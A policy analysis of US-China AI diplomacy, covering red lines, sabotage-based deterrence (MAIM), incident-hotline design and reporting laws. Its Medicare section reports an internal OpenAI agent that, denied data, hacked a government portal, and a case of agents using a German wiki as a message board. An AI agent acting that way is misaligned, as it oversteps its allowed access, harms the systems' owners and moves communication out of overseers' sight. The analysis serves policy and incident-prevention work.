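On 30 August, three weeks before the New York talks, a Chinese social media account criticised Anthropic and set conditions for the dialogue. The account, Yuyuantantian, is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Its writers said Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussions. They also wanted all participants to decide together what counts as a real security threat and what is "mere technological competition".

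Anthropic had given Beijing several reasons to resent it. It blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security. In 2026 it let a group of organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic could defend each decision on security grounds, but to Chinese officials it could look as though one American company was deciding which countries got to repair their software.

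No ministry signed the August post, so its conditions were easy to drop. The talks went ahead on 20 September, nine days before American companies made even a voluntary promise of outside audits in the White House accord. The conditions were therefore probably a bargaining position, or a message to a Chinese audience, rather than real requirements.

It could have done more damage if an Anthropic engineer had been in the American delegation. Beijing could have refused to meet until Washington removed the engineer, and Bessent would have had to defend a company that his own government had called a supply chain risk. With a briefing instead, Beijing would have had nobody to exclude. At a Track 1.5 meeting with several companies, the others could have carried on without Anthropic.

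Chinese companies can also become a subject of dispute. Shortly before a major internet conference in Wuzhen in November, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) adds that Microsoft had already offered one of DeepSeek's models to its customers. An American host who invited a DeepSeek engineer that week would have had to explain why the government was removing the company's products.

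Individuals can cause the same difficulty. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, amid allegations about a relationship with a Chinese woman whom some accused of spying. Beijing denies that she was a spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the matter in Shenzhen. If Huang had been in the delegation, even an unproven allegation might have forced Washington to replace him days before the meeting.

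### Testers as stand-ins

Government testers could take the companies' place in the delegation. A CAISI tester would have no product to sell, and could explain a common weakness in how companies seal off their test computers without naming any company. Chinese officials could bring people from Shanghai AI Lab, or Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Asia Society regards Zeng's inclusion as a sign to watch for, because he has technical knowledge and international experience.

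The American nuclear weapons agency has already helped spread one developer's safety work. It and Anthropic jointly built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous questions about nuclear technology. According to the Asia Society, other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum. American officials could describe this cooperation to their Chinese counterparts without bringing Anthropic to the talks or revealing what the classifiers look for.

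But China does not see CAISI as neutral, since it also assesses Chinese models for the US government. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented Trump's executive order. If that restriction still applies, its testers may have little they can share. American officials, including CAISI's, have also had little serious contact with China's AI safety specialists.

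Private evaluators, including the outside auditors that the White House accord requires, could fill some of these gaps. They would be freer to travel and speak, but the companies they examine would usually pay them, and their contracts may forbid them to discuss their findings.

The most practical choice for the next round is to have several companies brief government testers, put those testers in the delegation, and give a parallel Track 1.5 meeting one narrow question, such as the cyber minimum. A tester can explain how a company has behaved so far, but cannot promise that the company will run the same test on its next model. Bessent would still have to call the companies before offering Beijing such a promise.

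## How limits and incident warnings can be communicated without escalation

Suppose Bessent persuades the American companies to hold back any model above a certain level of hacking ability, and then tells Beijing. Chinese officials may ask why he chose that level, what the companies have already built and what he expects China to give up. A government that receives an accident warning may be just as distrustful, and may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

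### Why a guardrail can alarm a rival

A proposed threshold can reveal what its proposers have built. If Washington suggests that nobody release a model able to exploit 30 percent of previously unknown software flaws in a day, Chinese specialists will suspect that an American model is close to that figure. They may also conclude that Washington would accept any model below it, including one that scores 25 percent and is used by the NSA. Negotiators can reduce the first suspicion by choosing a figure from published test results, or by having outside specialists propose several levels before either government states a preference.

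A red line can sound like a threat, or like permission for anything it doesn't prohibit. In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals for such lines, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. This would stop an AI agent from starting one by mistake, but a Chinese officer could point out that an American general could still order one.

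Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and adding protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

Limits that a government sets for its rival are riskier than limits it sets for itself. In 1950 China warned through an Indian diplomat that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Beijing was serious, but its indirect warnings were easy to dismiss as a bluff. According to War on the Rocks, Washington never asked Beijing whether to take them seriously. American forces crossed the parallel, and Chinese troops entered the war that October.

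A proposed limit can also look like an attempt to hold the other country back. If both countries stop at their present level, the leader stays ahead, and if only the leader stops, the other can catch up, so any freeze favours one of them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. It also describes a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on safety grounds and wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". A Chinese reader could reasonably take the call for a slowdown and the warning about a Chinese lead as parts of the same policy.

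Americans have the opposite fear. The R Street Institute warns that if Washington limits its own companies, other countries can catch up or pull ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Rules about warnings and nuclear decisions avoid most of this problem, because neither country falls behind in AI by following them.

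A government may suspect that its rival made an uncheckable promise as cover for breaking it. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that AI pledges are harder to verify than missile counts. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A government that remembers this could respond to an unverifiable AI pledge by starting its own secret project.

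### Signals that are hard to fake

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government can deliberately give up its freedom to back down so that others believe a threat or promise it might later prefer not to carry out. He added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs to come with an assurance, because the other side has no reason to comply if it expects to be attacked anyway.

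In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have, partly because each government knows things about its own strength and intentions that its rival does not. Governments often have reasons to lie about these things, so their words alone prove little. In 1997 he distinguished two ways a government can make a message more credible. It can sink costs by taking on a burden in advance, for example by moving troops to a border. It can also tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember.

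A costly signal works only if sending it would hurt a liar more than an honest sender. Suppose an AI agent from an American company has broken into a Chinese power company, and Washington says it was an accident. Switching the model off for a week, even at great expense to the company, would not make that claim credible, because a government that had used the model for a deliberate attack could do the same once it had got what it wanted.

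Handing over the agent's activity records is easier and more convincing. An honest company only has to copy the relevant part, but a government faking them would have to invent thousands of entries that match what the Chinese power company's own computers recorded.

A government can make an AI limit more believable by passing a law instead of making a statement, or by letting an outside auditor publish a finding that a company broke the rule. Public promises probably constrain an American president more than they constrain a Chinese leader, who faces no competitive election, but they may not bind the next president.

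### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think governments should use threats to restrain the most dangerous AI projects. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The Daily Caller News Foundation lists the strategy's three parts as deterrence, keeping dangerous AI from others, and national competitiveness.

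Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the deterrence part of their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one country came close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear permanent domination or a disaster and would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter every country from trying. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. They argue that countries are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable, for example by making the steps of escalation clear to everyone and building data centres far from cities.

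Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough, in which case deterrence would fail, or wrongly conclude that one had happened, which could lead to a needless attack. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) threatens an attack on a country that has not attacked anyone.

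That difference matters for stability because a declared readiness to sabotage data centres gives both sides a permanent reason for the fear that made the missile example dangerous. Such a declaration also gives a country near the threshold a reason to work faster and in secret.

Defenders of announcing a line can reply that silence is no less likely to lead to escalation. If Beijing would sabotage an American superintelligence project, Washington is better off knowing where the line is than finding out by crossing it. That is a good argument for private conversations about what each government fears most, but a weaker one for announcing a line at superintelligence, because companies already use their models to help build the next ones and may cross it gradually. Such a line also lacks the assurance Schelling described, because a country that stops just short of it cannot be sure that its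 rival will notice and leave it alone.

MAIM would also make accident warnings harder to send. If Washington tells Beijing that an unreleased model has escaped and hacked a Chinese network, it also reveals that it has a model capable of doing so. Under a policy of sabotage, that warning could persuade Beijing to attack. American officials who foresaw this would be tempted to say nothing. A government that wants warnings from its rival should therefore promise not to treat a warning as proof that the sender has crossed a red line.

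### The parts of an incident channel

Soon after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl looked to the past for ways to reduce AI risk and proposed an AI incident hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024).

 
The two governments have since agreed to create such a channel, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

| Part | What specialists or officials have proposed | Position on 5 December 2026 |
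|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Urgent, large-scale danger to life or property; or a threat to national security | No published definition |
| Sender and recipient | Diplomats supported by technical agencies | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has named the channel's staff |
| Content | Technical facts, without blame | No published format |
| Deadline | Faster than existing hotlines | Bessent has promised swift notice but given no number of hours |
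| Reply | Emergency communication procedures | No published rule |
| Follow-up | Joint consultation and review | No published rule |

Only the channel's purpose and its two members are settled, so there is no agreed threshold for giving notice. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

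The most detailed public design for an incident channel is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the think tank IAPS. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. This definition would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would also exclude some incidents that could easily start a crisis. For example, an AI agent that enters a defence ministry's computers and copies nothing important endangers nobody, but the ministry may suspect espionage. A better threshold would also cover any unauthorised entry into the other government's systems, whatever the damage.

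Near misses are also worth reporting, though not always urgently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

The 2025 study covers both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. The two governments could likewise combine them, sending urgent warnings about serious events and discussing near misses at regular meetings.

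Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI send warnings for the United States, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for China. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to stop during a political quarrel. Jiang proposes a military hotline because automated cyber defences could escalate faster than people can intervene. The two proposals suit different accidents, and a civilian office is the natural place for a warning about a company's agent, but it would have to forward the warning immediately to the officers who might otherwise retaliate.

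An incident warning should help the recipient check the sender's claim. A useful message would include the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, the task the agent had received, whether anyone had stopped it, what the sender does not yet know, and when the next update would come. In Jiang's proposal, a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because it lets an official send a warning before the engineers have finished their work.

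Elmgren and Koh would keep blame and intelligence out of the channel and handle clearly hostile, state-directed incidents elsewhere. The sender can easily follow that rule because it knows whether it ordered an attack, but the recipient does not know and should be able to use the channel to ask.

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows why questions matter. Drawing on CNN reporting, Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Americans could not have warned Beijing about an AI error while they were unaware of it. A question to Beijing might have slowed them down, although they would have had reason to doubt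 the answer.

Replying will probably be the hardest part for China, because its officials wait for the top leadership to agree on a response. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says this can take days. The channel could allow for the delay by using two replies. A duty officer would confirm within an hour that the message had arrived, without needing permission, so the sender would at least know that somebody was reading. A considered answer would follow later.

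Godek and Elmgren propose an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that would supplement the channel with regular meetings. The two countries would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and domestic rules, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group would oversee specialised subgroups, and the two governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels would handle accidents with military AI in the physical world.

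The review after an incident is the most useful addition. If recipients learned weeks later how accurate a warning had proved, they would know how far to trust the next one. Beijing has often cancelled regular meetings, so the two governments should also agree to continue warnings even when meetings are cancelled.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, makes routine contact central to its advice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for the same reason. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Routine messages would suit such a relationship because each side could check small claims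 before having to rely on a large one.

### From a company to the other capital

A warning about a private company's model has to pass through several organisations before it reaches a rival government. Suppose an American developer's AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's computers, and the company's engineers notice the next day. They tell their managers and lawyers, who decide whether to tell the government. If they do, an American agency has to assess the report and pass it to Beijing, where someone must find the hospital and explain what to look for.

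The White House order of June 2026 and the September accord set no deadline for companies to report an incident. California and New York have passed laws that do, while China has general rules for cybersecurity incidents.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | AI developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
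| California's SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | AI developers, to an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police | 24 hours | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | AI developers, to the state | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | AI developers, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
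| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Most network operators, to the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for the more serious incidents | Since 1 November 2025 |

The California deadlines appear in the statute text published by Counsel Stack. For New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the 72-hour rule, the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the 24-hour rule, and IRMI gives the starting date. When the reporting period begins matters as much as its length. California counts from discovery, but a company in New York can investigate for weeks before it decides that an incident has occurred.

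Many incidents would also fall outside the American laws. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), although an incident in which a catastrophic risk comes about counts separately. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the laws passed so far would not cover cases like OpenAI's recent ones. If the agent in the hospital example endangered patients, the company would have 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, but it is unclear which American authority has jurisdiction over a hospital in China.

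California may share the reports it receives with the federal government but does not have to. Officials must also restrict access to reports about models that companies use internally, which are the reports most likely to concern an accident like those of 2026. According to the National Law Review, California law protects employees from retaliation if they report safety risks, so an engineer could speak up if managers stay silent. But neither state's law provides for notifying Beijing. At the federal level, the Asia Society finds that many agencies could contribute to risk-reduction diplomacy with China but that none is clearly responsible for it.

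On paper, China's rules require much faster reporting. The provincial regulator has one hour to tell the national regulator about a major incident, and operators of critical infrastructure must also report within an hour. But the rules focus on harm to an operator's own systems and do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its AI agent has broken into a computer abroad. They also do not specify who would tell Washington. The internet regulator would receive the report, but He Lifeng leads the dialogue, and the foreign ministry's arms-control department is responsible for AI, according to AsiaOne.

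Neither set of rules can therefore supply the channel with prompt warnings. The simplest improvement would be a single federal contact for American developers and an equivalent contact in Beijing. Developers would call within hours of finding that an agent has entered a foreign system, without having to explain the cause.

### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how long a warning can take even between friendly countries. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

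Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.

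At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address the responsible agency uses for tips from the public about security flaws, with a "security vulnerability" as the subject. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
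| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

More than half the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part, so companies also need to monitor their agents as they run. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. They would have exceeded California's 15-day limit if the law had covered the incident. It probably did not, since nobody was hurt.

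Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The email's content was better than its timing, because OpenAI described what the model had done, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But the follow-up mattered more than the first notice, since Australian ministers were not confident that they understood the incident until officials received a technical briefing on 22 September.

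The government also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That may be fair to the public, but other companies will notice that admitting an incident can lead to prosecution. OpenAI had already kept quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company later said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI has since introduced its own disclosure framework.

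Australia is an American ally, and its agencies had not noticed the intrusion before OpenAI reported it. If Chinese officials had found an American AI agent in a government health system in June, they would have had almost three months to suspect American intelligence before the company explained. By then, the explanation might have looked like an excuse prepared after the discovery.

### What a warning is worth

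This example uses invented numbers to show how much difference a believable warning could make. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in an important network and think an attack and an accident are equally likely. In 200 such cases, they would expect about 100 attacks and 100 accidents.

Washington sends a warning after 80 of the 100 accidents. In the other 20, the company notices too late or somebody decides to keep quiet. Washington also sends false warnings after 30 of the 100 attacks, blaming a malfunction to avoid retaliation. Chinese officials receive 110 warnings, 30 of them false. When a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 50 to 27 percent (30 ÷ 110). When none arrives, the chance rises to 78 percent, because 70 of the remaining 90 cases are attacks.

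Now suppose that every warning must include the company's activity logs, and that this makes false warnings so hard to produce that they follow only 5 in 100 attacks.

| | Accidents followed by a warning | Attacks followed by a warning | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without logs | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 27% | 78% |
| Warning with logs | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 6% | 83% |
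| Warning with logs, but most accidents found late | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20% | 54% |

Although the logs make a warning far more reassuring, they also make silence slightly more alarming, because once officials in Beijing expect an honest warning after most accidents, they will take its absence as evidence of an attack. A government that sets up a good channel but fails to warn about an accident because a company reported it late could be in more danger than it was without the channel. This is another reason to send a short notice while the investigation continues.

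In the last row, companies find most accidents as late as OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Silence then does very little to distinguish an attack from an accident, since it usually follows both. Even a warning with logs is less convincing than before, because honest warnings have become rare.

The effect of a warning also depends on how suspicious officials already are. If Chinese officials think an attack is 90 percent likely because the two countries are close to war, a warning without logs lowers that only to 77 percent, while one with logs lowers it to 36 percent. The Americans and Chinese who met in Thailand in 2024 had likewise concluded from their role-playing that an explanation is hardest to believe when relations are at their worst.

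Lim and Kok report that on 8 September the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese developers of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. If American officials believe that Beijing knows what its companies are doing, they will give less weight to a message that a company acted on its own.

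Logs would not be foolproof, because a state could edit them or give a real company's agent an innocent-looking task likely to lead it into the target. Editing is the easier problem to solve. Each day, a company could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with an outside auditor. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the logs, but it does not reveal their contents. After an accident, the auditor could use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the relevant log since the deposit. The company would hand over only the record of the agent's actions on the victim's computers, much of which the victim could already see, and keep the rest of the agent's work secret.

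### How people read such signals

Research on ordinary diplomatic signals suggests that officials would not all react to a warning as the example assumes. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with current and former members of Israel's parliament. The politicians read about a hypothetical dispute and judged whether a foreign leader would stand firm. Both public threats and military mobilisation made the leader seem more determined, as Fearon's theory predicts. But the politicians' belief in these signals varied more with their general views on foreign policy than with their experience.

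Reassurance may be harder to convey than determination. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments that asked Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most willing to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. The participants were not officials, but if officials react similarly, an accident warning might persuade the diplomats who already wanted restraint and leave the most suspicious generals unmoved. Evidence that each agency can check for itself would then be more useful than a carefully worded apology.

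*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analysed a crisis war game with 580 players. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the team could exploit one in its opponent's. Players who learned of their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence that they could hack the opponent was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces. A warning that an AI system has malfunctioned may therefore cause less panic than the simple missile example suggests, while boasts about AI hacking could do more harm.

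None of these studies tested a warning about an AI accident. A direct test could present teams of American and Chinese officials with the same unexplained intrusion. Some teams would receive no message, some a bare statement that it was an accident, and some a statement with logs that matched their own records. Researchers could ask each team how likely it thought an attack was, before and after the message, and record whether it retaliated. They could also vary how long the message took to arrive, since a warning that persuades people after two hours may only make them angrier after three months.
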